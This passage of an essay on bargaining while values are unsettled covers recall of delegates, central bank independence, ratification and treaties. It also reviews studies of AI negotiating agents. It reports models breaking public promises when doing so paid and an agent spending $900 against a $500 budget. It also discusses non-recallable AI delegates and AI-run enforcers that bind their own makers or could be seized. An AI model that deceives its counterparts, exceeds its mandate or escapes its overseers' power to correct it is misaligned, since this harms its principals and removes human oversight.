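The delegate's instructions should state its demand as a share of the total. If a flood shrinks the 100 units to 70, a delegate that must get 60 leaves the rival only 10, and a rival that could get 15 elsewhere will walk away. A demand for 60 per cent would give the deliberator 42 and the rival 28.

Deciding what the delegate may trade away is harder. Suppose it has won 30 units of ore and 30 of forest, and the rival offers 35 units of ore for all the forest. A delegate told to count every unit equally would accept, for a gain of 5. But suppose the deliberator has credence *c* that a unit of forest is worth three units of ore, and puts the rest of its credence in their being worth the same. The forest is then worth 30 × (1 + 2*c*) units of ore on average, which is more than 35 if *c* is above about 0.08. A deliberator with a tenth of its credence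 in the first view should therefore forbid the trade. It can usually do so safely, because it already owns the forest and no rival can claim it by committing first.

The alternative is to let the delegate guess what its principal would want. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tested this with employees in six offices who each brought a book to give away. After a five-minute chat about what a person liked to read, an AI agent traded on their behalf. Participants also ranked ten books, and the agents' rankings agreed with theirs on 61 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. The market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the participants, not because they traded badly. The participants presumably knew their own taste in books, whereas a deliberator that hasn't settled its values couldn't answer the delegate's questions however much time it had.

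### How much power of recall the principal can keep

A principal that can recall its delegate can correct a bad mandate, but the rival may then hold out in the hope of a recall. Suppose the two sides are dividing 100 units. The delegate demands 60, but the principal would settle for 20 if it recalled the delegate and took over the talks. The rival gets 40 by agreeing now. By holding out, it gets 80 if there is a recall and nothing otherwise. If the probability of recall is *r*, holding out gives the rival an average of 80*r*, which is more than 40 only if *r* is above 50 per cent. The principal can therefore keep up to a 50 per cent chance of recall and still get its 60 units.

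More generally, if the delegate demands *d* and the principal would settle for *s*, the rival agrees as long as

r < (100 − d)/(100 − s)

A delegate that demands 80 succeeds only if the chance of recall is below 25 per cent. For a demand of 50, the limit is 62.5 per cent. The limit also rises if the principal would insist on more after a recall. If the principal would never take less than 40, a delegate demanding 60 would succeed with any chance of recall below two-thirds.

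Some chance of recall is also useful if the rival has already bound itself to 80 without knowing about the mandate. A delegate that nobody can recall then gets nothing, while a 50 per cent chance of recall yields 10 units on average.

It is difficult to keep the chance that low, though, because once the rival has refused, the principal would rather have 20 units than nothing. A principal free to recall its delegate will therefore do so, and the rival can work this out in advance. Something other than the principal's wishes has to limit recall, such as a rule requiring a two-thirds vote that would probably fail. The rival may then try to influence the vote. If spending 5 units on a publicity campaign raised the chance of recall from 40 to 60 per cent, holding out would be worth 43 units after that expense, and the rival would pay for the campaign. The principal should therefore keep the chance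 of recall well below the limit.

A delay can have the same effect as an uncertain vote. Suppose the rival values units 10 per cent less for each year it waits, and the principal can't recall the delegate for seven years but is then free to. The 80 units that the rival would get after seven years are worth about 38 to it today, so it does better to take 40 at once. If the rival has already committed, the deliberator has to wait until the delay ends, as it does under eventual learning.

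The rival gains only from a recall that lowers the demand. The principal can therefore remain free to replace its delegate with one that demands the same share, or to stop it from selling forest.

*Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how current AI agents treat terms that one side can reopen. In the game, a seller can spend $8,000 to adapt a product for one buyer, which raises its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. The seller has to spend the money before the price is final, and the buyer can then offer next to nothing. One contract prevents this by giving the buyer an option to buy at $15,000 and ruling out any other sale. A renegotiable version also lets the buyer decline the option and name a new price.

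Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol played 288 games under each contract. Sellers adapted the product in every game with the strict option and in none with the renegotiable one. In a separate run, removing the instruction to maximise profit made no difference. In an earlier laboratory experiment with the same structure, human sellers invested in 91 per cent of pairs under the strict option, 67 per cent under the renegotiable one and 42 per cent with no contract. The renegotiable contract, which didn't really bind the buyer, influenced people but not the AI agents. A deliberator that can recall its delegate at will shouldn't expect rivals who use agents like these to respect the delegate's demand.

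### How language models negotiate

Language models reach most of the deals available to them, but how they divide the gains depends on the model and on what its principal writes. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a payment within ten rounds or get nothing, and only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. The models agreed 98.9 per cent of the time and captured 95.4 per cent of the possible gains, before counting the cost of delay. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost one side money in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, while the strongest never accepted one.

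When models from the same company negotiated with each other, buyers got an average of 70 per cent of the gains with Alibaba's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 40 per cent with OpenAI's. Strong models didn't always bargain well. Alibaba's best model kept only 27 per cent of the gains when it sold to the other companies' best models.

The split depended most on the discount factor, a number the principal can choose that sets the value of a deal in the next round compared with the same deal now. Each prompt gave the agent its own factor and the other side's, and these factors accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in shares that the design could explain. In economist Ariel Rubinstein's classic model, where parties take turns making offers, a party that proposes first to a rival with a factor of 0.9 gets about 16 of 100 units if its own factor is 0.4, and about 53 if it is 0.9. A principal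 in a hurry can therefore send a delegate that bargains as if it had plenty of time. Liang and Xu found that the best setting varied with the role and the model, so asking for more patience isn't always best. Their agents also knew each other's factors, whereas real rivals couldn't see the prompt, and every principal would claim to be patient.

Private instructions mattered much less in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a market for real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. AI agents then traded for them without human intervention, making 186 deals worth just over $4,000. People who asked for aggressive bargaining didn't pay less, and their items didn't sell for significantly more after Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices.

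The choice of model made more difference. Anthropic secretly ran versions of the market in which some people had Claude Opus 4.5 and others had the less capable Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market with a median price of $12. The two groups rated their deals equally fair. The other side couldn't see an agent's instructions, and the instructions didn't stop the agent from backing down, so they should have had little effect if Katz's argument is right. But a friendly market among colleagues is weak evidence about rivals with more at stake.

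### Firmness and good deals

When rivals are still open to persuasion, the best delegate to send is one that makes some concessions. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, ran 15,000 negotiations among five frontier models that didn't know each other's limits. The most successful model opened with extreme offers and then conceded enough to reach agreement, winning the largest share of the gains and closing the most deals. Cautious buyers that conceded quickly got the smallest share and closed the fewest deals.

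Bergemann and colleagues also trained smaller models on examples of negotiations, which roughly doubled the models' share but led to fewer agreements. Further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results, raised the number of agreements again but lost some of the extra share. A company that rewards its delegate for closing deals may therefore be teaching it to give way.

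Some models negotiate rigidly for no strategic reason. *LLM Rationalis?* compared four leading models with human negotiators. The people adapted to the situation, while the models opened at the extremes of the possible range and kept to fixed points regardless of their leverage. A delegate like that would ask for the same share whether having no deal would be comfortable or disastrous for its principal.

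Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, found that people and language models can achieve similar total gains while bargaining very differently. In their game, three players trade coloured chips that each player values differently. With three colours, groups of people achieved 59 per cent of the largest possible gain and groups of language models 62 per cent. People proposed trades that looked fair, which others often refused, while the models made generous offers that other models usually accepted. Statistical agents, which calculated the most profitable proposal from their estimates of the other players' values, did best, with up to 80 per cent, although other players rejected many of their offers. The language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024. In 2026, *PieArena* reported negotiation agents that outperformed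 trained MBAs from Yale.

People don't necessarily want to hand over control, even to a better negotiator. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) had 243 people play the chip game in groups of three, with a different kind of help in each of three games. An Advisor suggested moves, a Coach commented on the player's own ideas, and a Delegate acted for the player. Of the players, 44 per cent liked the Advisor best and 19 per cent the Delegate, but the groups' total gains rose significantly only when they had access to the Delegate. With the other two, people changed or ignored the AI's proposals, which were better than their own.

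A deliberator that insists on approving every offer may lose gains in the same way. However, the Delegate's advantage came from finding better trades, not from refusing to back down. Players who weren't using it gained more too, by 21.6 per cent.

### Delegates with published objectives

A published mandate can attract partners as well as resist rivals. Erlei's *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) studied sellers who, like car mechanics, understand the customer's problem better than the customer does. The sellers could let a language model diagnose the problem, choose the treatment and set the price. Some could use only a model instructed to maximise the seller's payoff, while others could choose among four objectives. In some versions, customers learned the model's objective, and in others they learned only that the seller had delegated.

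Erlei and Meub (2026) report in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* that sellers who cared about their customers could outcompete selfish ones by delegating to a model with a visible objective. When customers couldn't see the objective, they trusted the models less than human sellers. A deliberator could also delegate to a model with a visible objective, to reassure rivals that its delegate will keep a bargain or that its demand won't grow if they hold back.

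The other side still has to consider what an agent's published objective implies. In Erlei and Meub's simulations, buyers run by GPT-5.1 chose sellers by price and ignored the sellers' incentives to cheat. Announcements alone deserve less trust than published objectives. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) gave frontier models public promises in six one-off games, then let them act in private with no penalty for breaking their word. The models readily broke their promises when they benefited from doing so. Models may also exceed their instructions by accident. In an example from Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, a buyer hoped to spend $500 on a phone, and their agent bought one for $900.

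### Systems that hold their makers to a deal

An AI system could also bind the party that built it. Forethought suggests this as a way to enforce early deals between great powers. If the system already controlled the resources and enforced the terms even against its builder's interests, a government that became strong enough to take everything couldn't break the deal just because its leaders changed their minds.

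The other government would need to check, without learning military secrets, that the system works as described and has no hidden way for its makers to override it. Forethought thinks advanced AI might make this possible. But a deal that has to come early would rely on largely untested methods, so Forethought also considers more modest deals, which would expire after a time or cover only certain resources.

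An AI delegate that cannot be recalled would be an exception to a common aim of AI safety, that people should be able to correct or switch off the systems they build. A rival that knows a company can retrain its delegate overnight will treat this as a power to recall it. Giving up that power is dangerous if the delegate may be faulty. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the delegate has misunderstood its mandate and will sign a deal as bad as losing 100 units, and that it otherwise gains 60. If nobody can intervene, delegating is worth 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 100 = 12 units on average, less than the 20 that the deliberator could get alone. If there is a 40 per cent chance that people stop a faulty delegate in time and then settle for 20, delegating is worth about 26.

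The deliberator could try giving an outside auditor the power to stop the delegate for malfunctioning but not for asking too much. The rival would then have a strong incentive to argue that a demand for 60 is a malfunction.

### Retaliation by mistake

Automatic retaliation has the same problem in a more dangerous form. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged this to be a false alarm and didn't report an attack. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning. A machine programmed to retaliate after every warning would have launched a strike.

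If an automatic system has a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm each year, the chance of at least one in 30 years is about 45 per cent. If a person caught nine false alarms in ten, the chance of at least one getting through would fall to about 6 per cent.

That person might also refuse to retaliate against a real attack, but deterrence can survive some doubt. Suppose a rival would gain 20 units by seizing part of the deliberator's land and would lose 40 units from retaliation. Attacking is a bad bet if retaliation is more than 50 per cent likely, so the deliberator can leave the decision to someone who might refuse 40 per cent of the time. As with recall, the deliberator needs much less certainty than a machine would provide. If the land were worth 30 units to the rival, retaliation would have to be more than 75 per cent likely, and the same person would no longer deter it.

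A delegate may also mistake a hard offer for a threat and retaliate, because a deliberator with unsettled moral views may not be able to specify how to tell them apart. Letting a delegate refuse offers without approval is safer than letting it punish, because a mistaken refusal loses a deal, while a mistaken punishment may start a fight.

### When the mandate outlives its purpose

A deliberator that gives its delegate a temporary mandate may become locked into the values in that mandate without choosing to. Suppose the deliberator tells its delegate to count ore and forest equally until the deliberator has thought about the matter. Twenty years later, the delegate has sold most of the forest, towns have grown up around the mines, and their residents oppose any change to the mandate. The deliberator can still conclude that forests matter more, but little forest is left to protect.

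People may not notice when their agents get them worse terms, and the participants in *Project Deal* who got worse terms did not. One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned, which matched his taste but not his needs.

The deliberator could make the parts of the mandate about using and trading resources expire every few years unless it renews them. It can't do the same with the demand, because a rival that knows when the demand expires can wait for that date. A rival that values units 10 per cent less for each year of delay won't wait if the demand for 60 stays fixed for seven years. If the rival values them only 2 per cent less for each year, the demand has to stay fixed for 35 years, and by then few of the people who wrote the mandate would still be in charge.

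## Independent institutions that bind a society while it deliberates

A society can hold a position for longer than any one group of leaders stays in power by handing a decision to an independent body, requiring its legislature to approve every deal, or writing limits into its constitution and treaties. These arrangements can keep it firm with outsiders while its citizens go on arguing about what they want.

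### Why agreeing on goals is not enough

A government can do badly by choosing the best action at every moment, even if everyone agrees on its goals and it knows exactly what its actions will do. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) traced this problem, known as time inconsistency, to people acting on what they expect the government to do later.

One of their examples is a flood plain where society would rather nobody lived. Suppose 100 households would each gain 1 unit by building there, floods would cost each of them 3, and levees would cost taxpayers 150. Once the houses are built, the government does better to spend 150 on levees than to let floods cause 300 in damage. The households foresee this and build, and society ends up 50 units worse off. If the government could bind itself never to build levees, no household would build there, because the flood losses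 would exceed the gain.

This government has settled its values completely, but like the deliberator it loses because it is free to concede.

Kydland and Prescott apply the same reasoning to inflation, assuming that unemployment falls only when prices rise faster than people expected. Suppose unemployment is 5 per cent when inflation matches expectations, and each point of surprise inflation lowers it by a point. Voters want 3 per cent unemployment and no inflation. Their loss is the square of inflation plus the square of the gap between unemployment and 3 per cent.

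If people expect no inflation and get none, the loss is 4. The government can reduce it to 2 by creating 1 per cent inflation. But people learn to expect this, and the government then has a reason to create a little more. The process stops at 2 per cent inflation, when unemployment is back at 5 per cent and the loss is 8.

Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker breaks one, and suggest that Congress could delay changes to the rules by two years. In the 100-unit case, that delay would protect only a modest demand. A rival that values units 10 per cent less for each year it waits would value 80 units in two years at about 65 today, so it would hold out against any demand above 35. Kydland and Prescott also allow faster changes in emergencies, which gives a rival a reason to create an emergency.

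### A central banker with different priorities

Society can also give the decision to someone whose preferences differ slightly from its own. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, found that society can gain by appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than it does. If the banker in the example gives inflation four times as much weight as voters do, inflation settles at 0.5 per cent and the voters' loss falls from 8 to 4.25.

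The drawback appears when the economy suffers a shock. Suppose that each year events push unemployment up or down by 2 points, with equal probability. The voters' average loss is now 10 if the government decides for itself and about 7 with the banker. It is 8 with a banker who cares only about inflation, because that banker never cushions a shock. If the shocks are 4 points, the average loss is 20 with the banker who cares only about inflation and 16 with the government. Rogoff accordingly finds that the ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation.

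Society may not need a banker with different priorities. According to *Optimal Inflation Targets, ‘Conservative’ Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, an independent bank with the right inflation target does better than Rogoff's banker, provided that one year's unemployment doesn't carry over into the next. The target has to be lower than the inflation rate society wants, to offset the temptation to create more inflation. In the example with 2-point shocks, a banker who shares the voters' priorities but has a target of −2 per cent delivers zero inflation on average and a loss of 6.

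This suits a deliberator, because it can correct its bargaining position by changing an instruction without changing its values. The deliberator can also keep control of the goal while giving up control of the means. New Zealand's central bank, for example, has worked towards a target it agreed with the government, while choosing how to reach it. Citizens can then argue about the target in public, but no minister can quietly lower interest rates before an election.

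### Does independence cause low inflation?

Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared 16 wealthy countries and found that those with politically controlled central banks tended to have higher and more variable inflation. The inflation figures cover 1955 to 1988, according to Macmillan's *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence*. Alesina and Summers found little sign that political control affected growth, unemployment or real interest rates. Independence seemed to bring low inflation without harming growth or employment, though Rogoff's argument implies that it should make employment less stable when shocks are large.

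But a comparison of 16 countries can't show which came first. Voters who hate inflation might both create an independent bank and punish any government that lets prices rise. Their opinion would then be the cause of both the low inflation and the bank's independence. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* raises the more general objection that the studies may have found the proximate cause of low inflation but not the ultimate one. It also questions how researchers turned legal descriptions of independence into numbers, and objects that some samples mix periods of fixed and floating exchange rates.

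If the objection is right, a society can't become firm just by copying another country's institutions. If the citizens of a deliberating society don't much mind conceding, they probably won't mind overruling the body it set up to refuse concessions.

### The attempt to remove a Federal Reserve governor

Americans have argued about this kind of self-restraint since before they had a constitution. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts recalls that Congress printed so much money during the Revolutionary War that its currency became almost worthless. Congress realised that it would have to "tie its own hands", so it gave the job of keeping the currency sound to a bank whose directors answered only to private shareholders.

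The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has seven governors who serve staggered 14-year terms, and the President may remove them only "for cause". In August 2025, President Trump tried to fire one of them, Lisa Cook, over allegations, which she denies, that she committed mortgage fraud before joining the board. No president had tried to fire a governor in the bank's 111-year history. Cook argues that Trump wants to force the bank to lower borrowing costs.

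In June 2026 the Court voted five to four to let Cook stay in office while her lawsuit continues. The majority held that "cause" sets a substantial threshold and that the President should have given her notice and a chance to respond. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the majority did not decide whether the allegations would justify removing her. The majority also reasoned that if any past misstep could serve as a pretext, governors would feel that pressure when they voted. A president could then influence the bank's policy without firing anyone.

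On the same day, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court struck down similar protections for members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law. A president can now generally remove senior executive officials at will, and the Federal Reserve is the only exception so far. The majority justified that exception by citing the independent banks of the country's first decades. If Congress created a body to hold a bargaining position against other powers, the body would need a similar precedent, or a president could probably dismiss its members for refusing a deal.

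The Court left room for a second attempt to fire Cook, and in August 2026 the White House told her that Trump was again considering it, CBS News' *Trump mounts new effort to oust Lisa Cook from Fed board* reports. In October he set up a committee to investigate her, according to PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026). Its three members all hold posts in his administration. ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports that Cook has refused to appear before the committee, calling the process unfair. She remains in office. The committee has scheduled a hearing for 14 December, according to EconoTimes' *Lisa Cook Declines Dec. 14 Hearing in White House Removal Inquiry* (2026).

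So far the protection has held, but if one justice had voted differently, Cook could have lost her post while the case went on. A rival deciding whether to wait for an institution to give way would consider how narrow that margin was.

### Legislatures that have to approve the deal

Schelling's negotiators were firm because Congress had fixed their position by law. Congress can also strengthen negotiators by keeping the power to reject any agreement they reach. Political scientists call the idea that a negotiator can win better terms by needing the approval of a hard-to-please legislature the Schelling conjecture.

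The political scientist Robert Putnam gave the idea a general form in 1988. He described diplomacy as a two-level game, in which negotiators bargain with each other and with the people at home who must approve the result. In his terms, a country's "win-set" is the set of agreements those people would approve. Two countries can agree only if their win-sets overlap. A small win-set can push the agreement in a country's favour, but it also makes it more likely that the talks will fail.

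Suppose the deliberator is a society whose negotiator would accept 20 of the 100 units. The society's legislature has 100 members, of whom 40 would accept 20 units, 25 insist on at least 40, and 35 insist on at least 60. If ratification takes a simple majority, the rival has to offer 40, which wins 65 votes. If it takes two-thirds, the rival also needs votes from the members who are hardest to please, so it has to offer 60. The higher threshold raises the offer even though no member has changed their mind or come to agree with anyone else.

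Later work found several limits to this advantage. If the rival also has a legislature that won't ratify less than 50 units, the two-thirds rule makes any deal impossible, because the two sides need 110 units between them. In 1997, Helen Milner and Peter Rosendorff concluded from a formal model of trade talks that a legislature strengthens the negotiator only if it isn't too hostile to a deal; a more hostile one mainly prevents agreement.

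Keisuke Iida showed in 1993 that the outcome also depends on what each side knows about the other's politics. Suppose the two sides are dividing 100 units, and the rival thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that ratification will take 60 and a 70 per cent chance that 40 will be enough. Offering 60 leaves the rival with 40 units for certain. Offering 40 leaves it with 60 units seven times in ten, or 42 on average, so it offers 40 and the deal fails three times in ten.

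The historical evidence is also discouraging. *Double-Edged Diplomacy*, a 1993 collection of case studies edited by Peter Evans, Harold Jacobson and Putnam, found that leaders seldom tied their own hands on purpose and that the tactic rarely worked when they did. Leaders generally prefer to keep their freedom at home, and foreign governments can often judge for themselves what a legislature would accept.

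### When disagreement about values helps

In the example, the legislators disagreed only about how many units are enough. All of them preferred more to fewer, so the rival could win votes only by offering more. Members who want the units for different purposes can still hold out together. A third of them may want forests, a third hospitals and a third universities, and each group may refuse any treaty that leaves its cause fewer than 20 units. If they would divide the units equally, they will all reject any treaty that gives them fewer than 60 units in total.

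But the rival can exploit the groups' differences if the treaty can specify how they use the units. The rival could offer 40 units on condition that half go to forests and half to hospitals. Two of the three groups then get what they need, and the treaty passes with two-thirds of the votes. The deliberator loses 20 units because its members disagree about values. A rival could do the same to an agent whose moral theories bargain with each other, if its terms suited enough of those theories.

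Putnam noticed that divisions at home can help the other side get what it demands. At the Bonn summit of 1978, the United States wanted West Germany to stimulate its economy, and some Germans wanted the same thing. This overlap can make a good agreement possible, but it also means that a foreign government can get some of the votes it needs without offering concessions.

A society can protect itself by forbidding treaties that determine how it uses its own share, or by requiring every group to consent to a treaty. Requiring everyone's consent would slow the society down and let any group block a good deal. Forbidding terms about internal use is less restrictive and lets citizens settle the argument over forests and hospitals themselves. But it doesn't help when the dispute is over the rival's share. If half the legislators want the rival to promise not to build fish farms and the other half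 want land, the rival can make a deal with whichever half is easier to satisfy.

Disagreement about values therefore makes a society firmer when every side needs the same thing from the rival, but weaker when the rival can give one side what it wants at the expense of the others.

### Constitutions

In a 1989 article, the economist Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast studied an early case of a divided country that outsiders learned to trust. Before the revolution of 1688, English kings forced loans on their subjects and delayed repayment. Afterwards, Parliament controlled taxes and spending, and the king could no longer dismiss judges at will. North and Weingast reported that government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate the government paid fell from about 14 per cent in the early 1690s to about 3 per cent by the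 1730s. Being able to borrow helped it fight long wars against a larger France.

Whigs and Tories in Parliament fought bitterly over religion, the succession and the wars themselves, but lenders didn't need them to agree on any of this. The king's promise to repay was credible because he couldn't cancel a debt without Parliament, where people who had lent money, or sympathised with those who had, could block him.

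Other economic historians doubt that the constitution deserves so much credit. They found that interest rates stayed high for decades after 1688, rising and falling with wars. This suggests that outsiders may take a generation to trust a new institution, which is too long for a society that is still deliberating while its rival is about to commit.

The philosopher Jon Elster compared such arrangements to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster became more sceptical of the comparison. People who write constitutions often want to bind their opponents and successors rather than themselves. A society also has no equivalent of the crew, because the people who enforce its constitution are themselves members of the society.

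Elster's doubt matters most to a society that is still deliberating. A majority that fixes a minimum share of 60 units binds its successors to hold out for something they will almost certainly want, but if it also writes its own religion into the constitution, it ends the deliberation for everyone else. The same two-thirds rule would protect both clauses equally well, so a society has to be careful about which questions it protects this way.

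### Treaties with a date for review

A society can also bind itself to its rivals by a treaty with a set date for reconsidering it. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years. Forethought suggests that this may have made the treaty possible, since the signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would turn out to be.

The treaty also left open its hardest question, who owned Antarctica. Seven countries claimed parts of it, and some of the claims overlapped. No country had to give up its claim or recognise another's, but none could make a new claim while the treaty was in force. When the 30 years were up in 1991, the members agreed to ban mining and did not divide the continent.

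Forethought proposes something similar for great powers that expect advanced AI to bring them enormous resources. Their first deal could cover only resources likely to be useful within about 20 years, with a commitment to negotiate the rest near the end of that time. Each side could then make a deal without knowing how its own values will develop. Forethought thinks this uncertainty is a particular worry if leaders don't fully trust or understand the advice they get from AI systems.

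Whoever is stronger at the review can demand better terms, so the two sides would lose much of the gain from agreeing before they knew who would come out ahead. They would also have a reason to race for the stronger position, and the race might destroy the original deal.

Suppose each side has 50 units and can spend 10 on strengthening its position before the review. If only one does so, it gains 15 units from the other at the review.

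| | Other side holds back | Other side arms |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 50 | 35 |
| **You arm** | 55 | 40 |

Each side does better by arming whatever the other does, so both arm and end up with 40 units instead of 50. A limit on how far the review can change the shares would stop this. If the stronger side could gain no more than 5 units, a side facing an unarmed rival would end up with 45 units by arming and 50 by holding back. Against an armed rival, it would end up with 40 by arming and 45 by holding back. Neither side would then arm. However, a side strong enough to take everything could ignore the limit.

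A deliberator that expects to be weaker by the time of the review should also ask for the old terms to continue until both sides agree on new ones. If the deal instead lapses on a fixed date, the stronger side only has to wait. The Antarctic Treaty doesn't expire, so a member that wants better terms has to persuade the others or leave.

The parties could also watch each other between reviews. Forethought describes an arrangement in which both sides grow in proportion and each retaliates against small breaches before they become decisive. The nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites and inspections for this kind of monitoring. One of them also limited missile defences, so that both sides remained vulnerable and had less to gain by breaking the deal. Such an arrangement requires each side to see what the other is building, and Forethought warns that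 one side might amass the decisive technologies in secret.

### An enforcer that both sides build

Two great powers have no court or police force above them to enforce a deal. Forethought suggests that they could build an enforcer together, such as an impartial military run by AI systems and strong enough to deter either side from breaking the deal.

Such an enforcer has never been feasible, because one strong enough to enforce the deal is also worth taking over. If controlling it would win one side the other's 50 units, that side would gain on average by spending 5 units on any attempt with more than a one in ten chance of success. The other side can work this out too, so it has a reason to try first.

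Forethought thinks AI might change this, since both sides would design the systems and could in principle make them tamper-proof and easy to check. That would make it harder for either side to take them over. But these methods are largely untested, as are systems that hold their own makers to a deal.

The two sides could instead become dependent on each other by merging some of their functions. European countries gradually merged their trade policy, competition law and, in many cases, currencies during the 20th century, partly to make war between them less thinkable. Forethought also cites a proposal by Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib that rival powers develop frontier AI jointly. Merging leaves no separate enforcer to take over, but a deliberator that shares institutions with a rival may find it hard to reach its own conclusions.

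### What independence costs

An independent body can fall under the influence of the people it deals with most. Representatives of the Federal Reserve's regional banks, which commercial banks own, help set interest rates. A body that negotiates with a rival for 30 years may likewise come to see the rival's interests as reasonable. Its independence would then make it harder for citizens to correct it.

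Citizens may eventually destroy a body they can't hold to account. President Andrew Jackson vetoed a new charter for the Second Bank of the United States in 1832, accusing Congress of making "the rich richer and the potent more powerful", and easily won re-election. Roberts attributes the bank's downfall to its independence. The country then went without a central bank for about 80 years and suffered five major financial panics. A rival that expects such a revolt can wait for it, so an unaccountable body may be less firm in the long run than one that must regularly explain its decisions.

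The mandate can also come to act as a fixed set of values. Suppose the deliberator's constitution forbids any deal that gives the deliberator fewer than 60 units, unless two-thirds of citizens vote to change the rule. Years later, 60 per cent of them conclude that fish matter. They would rather have 30 units and the rival's promise of no fish farms, but they don't have enough votes to change the rule. The rule therefore keeps land ahead of fish, although nobody ever decided that land matters more.

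Lowering the threshold would help these citizens, but it would also help a rival that only pretended to want fish farms. The society could let citizens vote by simple majority to accept fewer units in exchange for a moral aim, provided the vote takes place several years after the proposal. A pretender would have to wait that long for its reward, but any help for the fish would be delayed too.

An institution's mandate unavoidably becomes somewhat hard to change, because outsiders trust the institution only if they can plan around it. Kydland and Prescott give the example of patents. Once an invention exists, society would do best to let everyone use it freely, but inventors who expected this would have had less reason to invent. People who have built businesses, careers or alliances on a mandate lose if it changes, and they will defend it even after most citizens have stopped believing in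 its purpose.
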